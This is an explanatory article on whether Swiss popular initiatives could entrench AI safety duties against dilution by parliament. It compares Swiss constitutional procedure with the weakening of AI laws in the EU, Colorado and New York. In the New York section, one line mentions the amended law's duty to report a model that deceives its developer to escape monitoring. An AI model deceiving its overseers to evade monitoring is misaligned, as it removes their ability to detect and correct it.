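# Can citizen-written constitutional text protect AI safety requirements from later weakening by parliament?

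## How do citizens write a rule into the Swiss constitution?

The federal popular initiative, which dates from 1891, lets 100,000 Swiss citizens propose a change to the national constitution and bring it to a binding vote. The citizens usually write the new article word for word. Parliament may oppose their text or offer an alternative, but may not edit what they wrote. The text becomes constitutional law if a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons (the member states of the Swiss federation) accept it.

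A parliament can pass artificial intelligence (AI) safety requirements, meaning legal duties to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, such as risk assessment, outside testing, incident reporting or a ban on dangerous training or release. The next parliament can repeal those duties, postpone them, narrow their scope, add exceptions or stop funding enforcement. Each of these changes is a dilution, meaning that the rule requires less in practice. The usual remedy is entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary statute. The popular initiative is an unusual kind of entrenchment because the people who write the rule are not the legislators who may later want to loosen it. Whether it would protect AI safety requirements better than a statute depends first on who can change the text and when.

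### Constitution, statute and ordinance

Swiss federal law has three main layers, each controlled by a different body. The Federal Council, the seven-member government, can issue ordinances on its own where the constitution or a statute allows it. The Federal Assembly, the two-chamber parliament, passes statutes. A new statute goes to a popular vote only if 50,000 citizens or eight cantons request one within 100 days. This vote is called an "optional referendum" and is decided by a simple majority of voters. Constitutional amendments always go to a popular vote, whoever proposes them, and need a majority of both voters and cantons. These rules are in the constitution, which the Swiss Parliament's *Manual* (2024) reprints in English.

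A transitional provision on the charge for heavy vehicles, in force only until a statute replaced it, set prices in the constitution itself, at 650 francs a year for a coach and 4,000 for a truck over 26 tonnes. The same clause let parliament adjust the rates by statute if road costs justified it, let the Federal Council change some tariff categories by ordinance, and said that the law could limit or abolish the charge. The figures therefore had almost none of the protection that constitutional text normally has, because statutes and ordinances could change them. Anyone drafting an AI article faces the same choice about how much to leave to ordinary law, both when setting a number and when writing a phrase like "the law may provide for exceptions".

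Citizens can use a federal initiative to change the constitution, but not to introduce or change a federal statute. Some cantons do allow initiatives on their own laws, according to ch.ch, the official guide for citizens. (A "general popular initiative" that would have covered federal statutes entered the constitution in 2003, but voters removed it in 2009 before anyone had used it.) A group that wants outside testing of AI models therefore has to put the duty into the constitution, even if the details would fit better in a statute. This is inconvenient for drafters, but the duty's place in the constitution is what protects it from later weakening by parliament.

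### Who holds the pen

Article 139 of the constitution allows two forms of initiative for a partial revision. In one, the general proposal, citizens state what they want and parliament writes the text. If parliament agrees with the aim, it drafts an amendment and puts it to the people and the cantons. If it disagrees, the people vote on whether to go ahead, and if they vote yes, parliament must draft the amendment within two years. The Parliament Act requires the draft to "correspond strictly" to the content and objectives of the initiative, but a parliament that opposed the initiative would still be writing the text.

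The other form is the specific draft, in which citizens supply the exact constitutional wording. Committees almost always choose this form. According to Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Volksinitiative* (2025), a factsheet from parliament's staff, nobody has submitted a general proposal since 1980. A committee may not mix the two forms.

Article 99 of the Parliament Act requires initiatives to go to the vote "as they stand". The only changes allowed are corrections of obvious translation errors and the formal adjustments needed to fit the new article into the constitution. Parliament's drafting committee makes these changes and must give the initiative committee a chance to comment. Parlamentsdienste explain the rule on the grounds that a draft-proposal initiative is a request to the people and the cantons, not to parliament, so parliament can only advise them how to answer.

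In 1890 the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, worked on a bill that would have let citizens propose constitutional changes in general terms only. The Council of States, the smaller chamber, added the fully drafted initiative, whose text would go directly into the constitution if voters accepted it, and gave parliament the right to make a counter-proposal. The liberals who then dominated parliament opposed the drafted form, while the left and the Catholic conservatives wanted it because it would let a minority force a vote on matters the majority preferred to leave alone. The National Council accepted the addition by 71 votes to 63, and voters approved the change in July 1891. Citizens can still draft the text themselves, and parliament can still make a counter-proposal.

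### From committee to vote

An initiative begins with a committee of 7 to 27 people who have the right to vote. The committee writes the text and submits it to the Federal Chancellery, the government's administrative office. The Chancellery arranges the translations and carries out a preliminary examination of form, checking that the signature sheet contains the elements the law requires and that the title does not mislead, cause confusion or advertise anything. It then publishes the title, the text and the committee members' names in the Federal Gazette. From publication, the committee has 18 months to hand in 100,000 valid signatures.

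After that publication, nobody can change the text, not even its authors. A committee that finds a loophole in the third month must either accept it or start again.

The signature requirement has become easier to meet relative to the size of the electorate. Le News' *Chart of the week the rising number of popular initiatives in Switzerland* (2022) puts 100,000 signatures at about 2% of Swiss voters, whereas the 50,000 required in 1891 came to about 8%. The number doubled in 1977. Collecting that many is still a big logistical job. Each supporter has to write their name and sign by hand, and add a date of birth and address. The committee needs separate sheets for each commune, because the communes check the signers against their electoral registers before the sheets go to the Chancellery. Some entries always fail, so a prudent committee collects well over the minimum.

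*Eidg. Volksbegehren*, a description of the process by the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei), reports that committees now regularly hire professional organisations for at least part of the collecting, and that a committee with enough money can outsource much of the work. The system is vulnerable to forgery because communes confirm that a signer exists and may vote, but have no specimen signatures in their registers to compare. Early in 2024, after a rise in reports of suspected forgery, the Chancellery began to examine both certified and rejected entries for patterns such as clusters of wrong birth dates. It extended these checks to all cantons and all initiatives and referendums in September 2024, and it passes suspicious sheets to the federal prosecutors with a criminal complaint. Entries can also be invalid for innocent reasons, such as when people move house or sign the sheet of the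 wrong commune. The affair has made it harder to start a new campaign, because hired collectors now bring a legal and reputational risk and the campaign needs a larger margin above 100,000 signatures.

Once the Chancellery has confirmed the signature count, the authorities face deadlines too. The Federal Council has one year from submission, or 18 months if it prepares a counter-proposal, to send parliament a dispatch (an explanatory report with a draft decision). Parliament has 30 months from submission to decide on its recommendation, and it can add a year once one chamber has taken a decision on a counter-proposal. If the two chambers cannot agree in time, the Federal Council must order the vote, so parliament can delay an initiative but cannot block it by doing nothing. The vote takes place within 10 months of parliament's decision, or within 16 months if federal elections intervene.

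The new text takes effect as soon as the people and the cantons approve it, unless the text provides otherwise. For example, the ban on covering the face in public became Article 10a of the constitution on 7 March 2021, the day of the vote. The details came later in an implementing law, the statute by which parliament turns constitutional text into detailed rules.

If everyone uses the full time allowed, 58 months can pass between the first signature and the vote. With the extra year and an election in between, this rises to 76 months (more than six years). The delay is awkward for a rule about AI because the committee must fix the wording before it collects any signatures, and voters may be judging that wording five years later. A threshold that refers to a particular technique or amount of computing power could be out of date before it becomes law.

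### What parliament can do before the vote

Parliament cannot rewrite an initiative, but it must declare one invalid, in whole or in part, if any of three written grounds applies.

- Unity of form: the initiative must be either a general proposal or a finished draft throughout.
- Unity of subject matter: its parts must have a factual connection with one another, so that voters do not have to swallow one demand to get another.
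- Mandatory international law: the text must not violate the small core of rules that bind every state. Parlamentsdienste list the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, torture and slavery, the basic principles of the law of war, and those guarantees in the European Convention on Human Rights that hold even in an emergency.

These limits are narrow. An initiative that conflicts with an ordinary treaty, such as a trade agreement, does not breach them. The procedure also favours holding a vote. If the chambers disagree about whether an initiative is valid and the chamber that considers it valid holds its position, the initiative stands. In more than a century parliament has declared four initiatives wholly invalid and one partly so. One of the four demanded a temporary cut in military spending, and parliament declared it invalid because it found that the timetable had become impossible to keep,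 a ground that Article 139 does not mention.

Duties to assess, test and report on advanced AI would probably meet all these requirements. The more likely problems are avoidable drafting mistakes. A committee in search of allies might combine safety testing with a tax on data centres or protection for workers who lose their jobs to automation, which would put the initiative's unity of subject matter in doubt. Or it might set a calendar date that passes while parliament is still deliberating. The ruling on validity comes only after the committee has gathered its signatures, so a mistake like this could waste that work.

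If the text is valid, parliament recommends that voters accept or reject it. It nearly always recommends rejection. It can also answer with a counter-proposal, and the kind it chooses greatly affects how long the result will last.

A direct counter-proposal is constitutional text that parliament writes on the same question as the initiative, and it appears on the same ballot. If accepted, it is just as firmly entrenched as the initiative would be. An indirect counter-proposal does not compete with the initiative on the ballot. It is usually a statute, which parliament may publish straight away or hold back until the initiative has failed or its committee has withdrawn it. The Swiss government's *Individual taxation* page identifies the Federal Act on Individual Taxation, which ended the joint taxation of married couples, as an indirect counter-proposal to an initiative for fair taxation.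 Voters accepted the act on 8 March 2026 with 54.26% in favour, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject plan to cut broadcasting fee and back individual taxation* (2026). Because it is a statute, it needed no majority of cantons, and a later parliament can amend it.

A counter-proposal is also a bargaining offer to the initiative committee, which can withdraw its initiative at any time until the Federal Council sets the date of the vote. A clause on the signature sheet lets the committee do this without the consent of the 100,000 people who signed. Since 2010, the committee has been able to withdraw conditionally if the indirect counter-proposal is a statute. If voters then reject the statute in a referendum, the initiative is reinstated.

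Parlamentsdienste count how these exchanges ended over five legislative terms, from late 2007 to March 2025. Parliament recommended rejection of 92 initiatives in that time, and the count contains no case in which it recommended acceptance. (Nine more left parliament without any recommendation, because the chambers disagreed or the committee had already withdrawn.) Adding up the terms gives this picture:

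| Parliament's answer, besides recommending rejection | Initiatives | Withdrawn | Rejected at the vote | Accepted at the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counter-proposal | 58 | 5 | 50 | 3 |
| Direct counter-proposal | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Indirect counter-proposal | 26 | 12 | 9 | 5 |

When parliament made no offer, committees hardly ever withdrew their initiatives, but they withdrew 19 of the 34 that received one. As the last column shows, initiatives that met an indirect counter-proposal and still went to the vote won 5 times out of 14, against 3 out of 53 where parliament offered nothing. The more plausible explanation is that parliament makes offers when it thinks it might lose, not that counter-proposals help initiatives to win.

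An indirect counter-proposal is tempting but dangerous for an AI safety campaign. It could contain every duty the committee asked for, be better drafted, and take effect years earlier than a constitutional article and its implementing law. But the duties would be in a statute, which parliament could later weaken, and the campaign set out to prevent that. Conditional withdrawal protects the committee if the statute is rejected in the first referendum, but not if parliament weakens it afterwards.

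### The cash vote of March 2026

When a committee refuses a direct counter-proposal, voters decide on the initiative and the counter-proposal in the same ballot. The vote on cash of 8 March 2026 was only the fourth of this kind since 1987, according to *L'argent liquide aura sa place* (Buchwalder 2026), written for the University of Bern's database of federal votes.

The Swiss Freedom Movement, a group that feared that cash would gradually disappear and that the state would monitor digital payments, launched the initiative in 2021 and submitted more than 136,000 valid signatures in February 2023. The text required the Confederation to ensure that coins or banknotes were always available in sufficient quantity, and it made any replacement of the Swiss franc subject to a vote of the people and the cantons. The Federal Council thought the aim respectable but the wording too imprecise. It made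 a counter-proposal, which was to add to the constitution two sentences already in federal statutes, one naming the franc as the Swiss currency and the other making the Swiss National Bank responsible for the supply of cash. Parliament adopted the counter-proposal unchanged. By 179 votes to 15 in the National Council and 44 to 1 in the Council of States, it recommended that voters reject the initiative and accept the counter-proposal.

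The committee did not withdraw its initiative. It objected that the counter-proposal did not mention coins and banknotes, which might allow "cash" to take a non-physical form. It also objected that a duty on the National Bank would not oblige commercial banks to give the public cash. Buchwalder regards both texts as symbolic, since neither created a right to pay in cash or an obligation to accept it.

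On the ballot paper from the canton of Uri, question A asked whether voters accepted the initiative and question B whether they accepted the counter-proposal. Voters could answer yes to both. Question C, the tie-break, asked which of the two should enter into force if the people and the cantons accepted both. Until 1987 voters could reject both texts but approve only one, which split the supporters of change between two proposals and made the existing law more likely to stay in force.

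If both texts pass but voters and cantons prefer different ones on question C, the tie-break, the text with the higher combined score enters the constitution. Under Article 139b, officials add each text's percentage of the popular vote to its percentage of the cantonal votes. Suppose that 52% of voters prefer the initiative, while 13 of the 23 cantonal votes go to the counter-proposal. The initiative gets 52 plus 43.5, or 95.5, and the counter-proposal gets 48 plus 56.5, or 104.5. The counter-proposal enters the constitution, although most voters preferred the initiative.

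In March 2026, the initiative failed on question A, with 54.4% of voters and 14 of 23 cantons against it. The counter-proposal won 73.4% of voters and every canton. The answers to question C therefore had no effect, but 62.6% of voters and 21 cantons preferred the counter-proposal, while only Ticino and Jura preferred the initiative. Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026) reported matching figures from the final count, with 45.6% for the initiative and more than 73% for the counter-proposal.

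The campaign still made the two sentences about the franc and the National Bank harder to change. Before the vote, parliament could have amended either by ordinary statute. Now that would take a majority of voters and of cantons. The counter-proposal also met the initiative's demand about replacing the franc, because the constitution now names the franc as the currency and naming another would require a constitutional vote. The committee lost its specific wording on coins and banknotes, and with it whatever hold on the commercial banks that wording might have given. Polling after the vote found that public support for cash had been clear from the outset and that people were choosing between the two versions. An AI initiative could meet the same response. Parliament could answer a detailed duty of outside testing with a sentence committing the Confederation to protect people against the dangers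 of AI, and voters who liked the aim might well prefer the milder text.

### How many succeed

Between 1891 and early April 2025, committees launched 539 initiatives. Of these, 153 did not get enough signatures, and committees were still collecting signatures for 16. The other 370 qualified. Committees withdrew 108 of them, and 235 went to a vote, where the people and the cantons accepted 26. Most of the rest were still with the Federal Council or parliament, or awaiting a vote.

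Voters have since rejected five more initiatives. Two failed in November 2025, one for a universal duty of civic service and one for a tax on large inheritances. The inheritance tax got 21.7%, and gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse November 2025* (2026) found in its survey that voters, including many on the left, considered it too extreme. The cash initiative, one to cut the broadcasting fee and one for a climate fund all failed on 8 March 2026 (gfs.bern, *VOX-Analyse März 2026*, 2026). By that date, voters had accepted 26 of the 240 initiatives put to a vote, which is a little under 11% of those voted on and closer to 5% of all those launched.

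Initiatives have also become much more common. Le News counts an average of fewer than one a year between 1891 and 1970, more than two a year from the 1970s, and more than four a year since 2000. They vary so much that the average success rate is a poor guide to any single text's chances. According to Année Politique Suisse's *Die politische Zahl* (2022), the 1993 proposal to make 1 August a national holiday won 84% of the vote, the highest yes share of any initiative up to the start of 2022. An AI article that placed costly duties on companies, against the advice of the Federal Council and both chambers, would be much harder to pass than a national holiday.

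## How are AI safety statutes weakened after they pass?

Voters accept roughly one in nine of the initiatives that reach a vote, so a campaign has little reason to try one if ordinary statutes are safe from weakening. The record of AI statutes is short, but it gives plenty of reason to doubt that they are. The European Union (EU) postponed the central duties of its AI Act six days before they were due to begin. Colorado repealed its AI act before it took effect. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and removed it within a year.

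A rule can lose force by five routes:

- Repeal: the legislature deletes the duty, with or without a milder replacement.
- Postponement: the duty stays on the books, but its start date moves.
- Narrower scope: a new definition, threshold or exception releases some companies or systems from the duty.
- Weak enforcement: fines fall, money runs short, or the responsible authority decides not to act.
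- Override: a higher level of government displaces the rule, by legislation or through the courts.

One bill often combines several of these changes, and some had good arguments behind them. Entrenchment makes a sensible correction as hard to pass as a harmful change, so the reasons for each change matter as much as its content.

### The EU's digital omnibus

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Providers must manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and complete an assessment before selling these systems. The duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in products.

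In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package amending several digital laws. Its AI part became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation delayed the duties for high-risk AI by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for products, to 2 August 2028.

The effect will last much longer for many systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The omnibus clarifies that if one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Postponing the start date therefore exempts another year or more of new systems, for as long as their designs don't change significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

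Other amendments lower the duties themselves. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures that support this understanding, but nobody has to guarantee any particular level of it. The definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk, has also changed. It now excludes AI that serves only convenience or performance, but still includes any part whose failure would endanger people. Machinery moved from the act's main regime to its own sectoral law, where the Commission must have matching requirements in place by August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also list the cases where companies can skip individual duties because other EU product law protects people equally well. Parliament and the member states can object to the list, but it doesn't require new legislation.

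The same regulation tightened the act in other places. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, inspect the premises of companies it supervises and impose daily penalties. It did not change the start date for the chapter on general-purpose models, which contains the duties most relevant to advanced AI, such as evaluating the most capable models and reporting serious incidents. The National Law Review therefore warned companies against treating the omnibus as a broad pause.

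The European Commission presented the package as a way to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens. The more practical reason in the regulation's recitals is that the technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities that should supervise companies. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the European Parliament backed a delay on this ground by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and added fixed dates so that companies could plan.

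It is hard to say whether this delay was a sensible correction. Companies can't pass an assessment until someone has set up the assessors, but the delay was partly due to governments that had not done their share of the work. The same could happen with a Swiss AI article if parliament took its time over the implementing law, the authorities were not ready, and this became the argument for waiting. Putting the start date in the constitution would stop parliament from moving it, but companies might then face duties that nobody could yet explain to them.

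### Colorado's two-year retreat

Colorado's law concerned discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters rather than catastrophic harm, but all five routes appear in its short history. Senate Bill 24-205, adopted in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also required risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments.

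Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 Governor Jared Polis called a special session, where lawmakers failed to agree on amendments and delayed the act instead. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis feared high costs for the state, local governments and businesses. The delaying bill was titled "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems", but the official summary in Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) describes only one effect, a new start date of 30 June 2026.

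On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in federal court, and the US government joined the case on xAI's side. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the government argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling discrimination based on race, sex and religion. It objected in particular to the act's exception for algorithms designed to promote diversity or redress historic discrimination.

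Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, then joined xAI and the federal government in asking the court to pause the case. In their motion, which StateScoop quotes, Weiser said he did not intend to write the act's detailed rules before the legislative session ended, or to enforce the act before those rules were finished. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that on 27 April a magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties for violations committed up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law. The legislature had not yet changed any of the act's duties, but companies no longer had to fear a penalty on 30 June.

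Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. It removed the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Companies must still tell consumers about automated tools that materially influence important decisions, and explain adverse outcomes. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that companies must keep records and that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The new start date is 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit might delay it again.

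Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* recounts that technology companies had argued the original act would drive business out of Colorado. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the repeal with a wider worry about overregulation, also seen in the federal campaign against state laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own act. The replacement had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the 2024 act, also sponsored the delay and the replacement. This supports the view that lawmakers were repairing an unworkable statute, but it also means that a law can lose its main duties even when the majority hasn't changed and the law's sponsors are still in office.

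### New York signs a law and rewrites it

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is closer to the kind of rule a Swiss safety campaign might want. It covers frontier models, the AI systems that need the most computing power. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from releasing a model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or an AI committing crimes without meaningful human intervention.

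Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would then rewrite it, which New York calls a chapter amendment. She had reportedly threatened to either replace the whole text with California's weaker law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she said the bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough. Hochul signed the rewrite, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026.

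| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonably dangerous models | Developer may not release them | No ban; large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing the risk |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Report if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Report if it results in death or injury |
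| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The ban is the most obvious loss, but the change to incident reporting may matter nearly as much. The theft of a frontier model no longer triggers a report if nobody has yet been hurt with it. The original wording would have required a report of any theft that clearly raised the danger, while the authorities still had time to act. The amended act requires a report without any injury in one case, when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

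The revenue threshold also changes who has to comply. AI developers can raise and spend enormous sums while earning little (City & State, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). A test based on computing costs would have covered more of them, including some in China.

Some changes strengthened the law. The threshold for catastrophic risk is now more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise these developers and have the power to write rules. The developers will pay the office's costs, which makes it harder to weaken the law by cutting its funding.

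Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the retreat to pressure from the technology industry. The New York Law Journal (2025) also describes companies pressing their views aggressively. Hochul argued that the rewrite would give New York and California a shared benchmark. The bill's sponsors still considered the result a victory because they had kept the 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in California, and won the new office. Given the veto threat, they may well have got the best deal available.

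This bargain falls between weakening a bill before enactment and weakening a law afterward. New York formally had one statute in December and a weaker one in March, but the governor had agreed to sign the first only in exchange for the second. California's bills clearly belong in the first category. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later after significant changes that, according to City & State, powerful AI developers had sought.

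Entrenchment could not have protected SB 1047, because it never became law. A Swiss initiative would help at that earlier stage because the government cannot veto it and parliament cannot edit its text. The nearest Swiss equivalent to Hochul's bargain is the indirect counter-proposal, which an initiative committee can refuse.

### Override from Washington

Valid federal law overrides state law, including state constitutions, so a state may lose an AI law it wants to keep. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1.

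President Trump then tried another way, through an executive order of 11 December 2025. It directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The order also created a task force to bring lawsuits, and the firm's lawyers thought the New York and California laws could be prime targets. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the administration needed either the courts or Congress. It went to court against Colorado's act, and in March 2026 it published a legislative framework calling for federal law to displace state AI laws, including those on AI development.

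The administration argued that 50 different sets of rules would hold back innovation and weaken the country in the AI race. A single standard would be simpler for companies. Its effect on people's safety would depend on what it required, and the phrase "minimally burdensome" suggests that it would require little.

A Swiss canton that passed its own AI law would be in a similar position to Colorado, since federal law overrides cantonal law. No higher domestic government could override an article in the federal constitution. Outside pressure would have to come through treaties, such as an agreement with the EU on trade in products that contain AI.

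### Switzerland has little to dilute

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council chose light AI regulation. It decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to change Swiss law where the convention requires it. It plans to make most changes sector by sector, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights. Non-binding measures, such as industry commitments, are to supplement legislation. The government said it wanted to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights and increase public trust in AI.

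The convention leaves states much freedom in dealing with private companies and does not require outside testing of frontier models. The Federal Council asked for a draft implementing bill by the end of 2026, covering subjects such as transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. The draft must then go through public consultation and both chambers of parliament, and it may face an optional referendum. Binding duties are therefore some years away. The planned subjects do not include a ban on dangerous training or release.

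Angela Müller, who runs AlgorithmWatch in Zurich, wants companies to meet legal conditions before their AI products reach the market. In *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, Heimann's interview with Müller, the headline attributes the slow pace of Swiss regulation to intensive lobbying. The Federal Council's stated preference for innovation would also explain much of it.

The government has also been cautious about acting on severe risks. In the autumn session of 2026, the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 other members of the National Council submitted a motion for a binding international agreement to control severe risks from especially powerful AI. It would instruct the Federal Council to use the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 to start work on the agreement. In November the Federal Council opposed the motion, though it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's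 *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The motion would still bind the government if both chambers adopted it. Even then, it would only commit Switzerland to seeking an international agreement and would place no duty on developers in Switzerland.

The counter-proposal on cash could move two existing sentences from statute into the constitution, but AI safety duties are not yet in any statute. An AI safety initiative would have to both create and protect them, and probably also create an authority to supervise compliance. Waiting for parliament to act first would leave the duties as open to later weakening as the statutory ban on new nuclear plants.

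The table shows what constitutional text would block, assuming that parliament and the authorities follow it. Some answers depend on whether the text is directly applicable, meaning precise enough for authorities and courts to apply without an implementing law.

| Route | Example | Would constitutional text block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Colorado's duty of reasonable care | Yes. Removing the duty would take another vote of the people and the cantons. |
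| Postponement | The EU's high-risk duties | Yes, if the text is directly applicable or sets a deadline. Otherwise parliament can delay the implementing law. |
| Narrower scope | New York's revenue threshold | Partly. Parliament could not contradict a definition in the text, but could interpret a vague one narrowly. |
| Weak enforcement | Colorado's decision not to enforce for the time being | Mostly no. The text could require an authority and penalties, but budgets and day-to-day decisions would remain with parliament and the government. |
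| Override from above | The federal challenge to Colorado's act | Yes within Switzerland, where no government stands above the federal constitution. Conflicts with treaties would remain possible. |

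## What does the double majority add?

Removing a duty from the Swiss constitution requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. This double majority would protect the text of AI safety requirements from removal, but a campaign must first win the same double majority to get the text adopted.

### How the count works

Article 142 of the constitution, as printed in the Swiss Parliament's manual, gives half a vote each to Obwalden, Nidwalden, Basel-Stadt, Basel-Landschaft, Appenzell Ausserrhoden and Appenzell Innerrhoden, and one vote to each of the other 20 cantons. The 26 cantons therefore have 23 votes in total. A proposal needs at least 12 to pass, because a tie at 11.5 counts as a rejection.

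A canton counts as a yes if most of its voters say yes, as ch.ch's *Popular majority and majority of the cantons* explains. A canton that accepts a text by a handful of votes counts as much as one that accepts it by four to one, so a campaign with very strong support in a few places can win the national vote and still lose.

The people and the cantons sometimes disagree. Sager and Vatter (2013), in *Föderalismus contra Demokratie*, counted nine proposed amendments since 1848 that won a majority of voters but not of cantons, and three that won a majority of cantons but not of voters. Two of the three were popular initiatives, one in 1910 for electing the National Council by proportional representation and one in 2002 against abuse of the asylum system.

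Suppose an initiative requiring outside tests of advanced AI models wins 53% of the vote and 10.5 cantons. It fails because it is 1.5 cantonal votes short of a majority. Now suppose a similar article is adopted, and ten years later parliament proposes to delete it. If 55% of voters and 11 cantons approve the deletion, it fails too, and the article stays in force although only 45% of voters wanted to keep it.

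Supporters of the article need both majorities to adopt it, but they can keep it by denying their opponents either one. They can do this with half of the national vote or with 11.5 cantons.

### What it takes to weaken a rule

| Where the duty stands | Who must agree to weaken it |
|---|---|
| Ordinance | The Federal Council alone, within the limits of the constitution and the statute |
| Statute | A majority of those voting in each chamber of parliament. If 50,000 citizens or eight cantons request a referendum within 100 days, also a majority of voters |
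| Constitutional article | Always a majority of voters and at least 12 of the 23 cantonal votes. Parliament can propose the change by a majority in each chamber, and 100,000 citizens can propose it through a new initiative |

Parliament can repeal a statute with the votes of a minority of its members. A chamber can take decisions when more than half of its members are present, and an ordinary decision needs only a majority of those who vote. If 101 members of the National Council and 24 members of the Council of States attend and all of them vote, 51 votes in the National Council and 13 in the Council of States are enough.

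The table also shows that when parliament weakens a statute, the change goes through without a vote unless opponents collect enough signatures for a referendum. Defenders of a constitutional article still have to persuade voters, but they can't lose the article just because they were too short of money or too busy with another campaign to collect signatures.

The optional referendum gives opponents of a weaker statute a real chance to block it, though they may lose. On 29 November 2026, 54.3% of voters accepted changes to the War Materiel Act, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export rules* (2026). The changes ease arms exports to 36 partner countries, even when they are involved in armed conflicts, and relax the limits on re-exporting Swiss-made equipment. Because the rules were in a statute, only the national total counted.

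If the export limits had been in the constitution, 54.3% of the vote might not have been enough to loosen them. Swissinfo's *Reconciling majority and minority interests* describes a March 2013 vote in which more than 54% of voters approved a constitutional article to help parents combine work and family. The government and both chambers of parliament supported the article, but it failed because it did not win a majority of the cantons. The comparison is limited because arms exports and childcare appeal to different voters. Cantons that rejected the family article might have accepted looser limits on arms exports.

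Parliament can bypass the compulsory vote in one way, for a limited time. Under Article 165 of the constitution, it can pass an emergency act that has no basis in the constitution if the matter can't wait and an absolute majority of all members in each chamber agrees (101 votes in the National Council and 24 in the Council of States). The act must expire within a year unless the people and the cantons approve it, and parliament may not renew it if it fails in a popular vote. In an economic or security crisis, parliament could in principle use such an act to exempt companies from a constitutional AI duty for up to a year without a popular vote. A year is a long time in AI development, so this gap matters much more for an article meant to stop dangerous training or release than for one on, say, pensions.

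The double majority applies to changes in the constitution's wording. A federal statute that departs from that wording without repealing it does not need a double majority, and Article 190 requires the courts to apply it.

### How few people could block a change?

The cantons differ so much in size that a very small minority could, in theory, defeat an amendment. A tie among the cantons is enough to defeat it, so opponents need only 11.5 cantonal votes. The smallest blocking minority would be exactly half of the voters in the smallest cantons that add up to 11.5 votes, with everyone else in the country voting yes. If turnout is the same everywhere, this minority's share of all voters is half of those cantons' share of the electorate.

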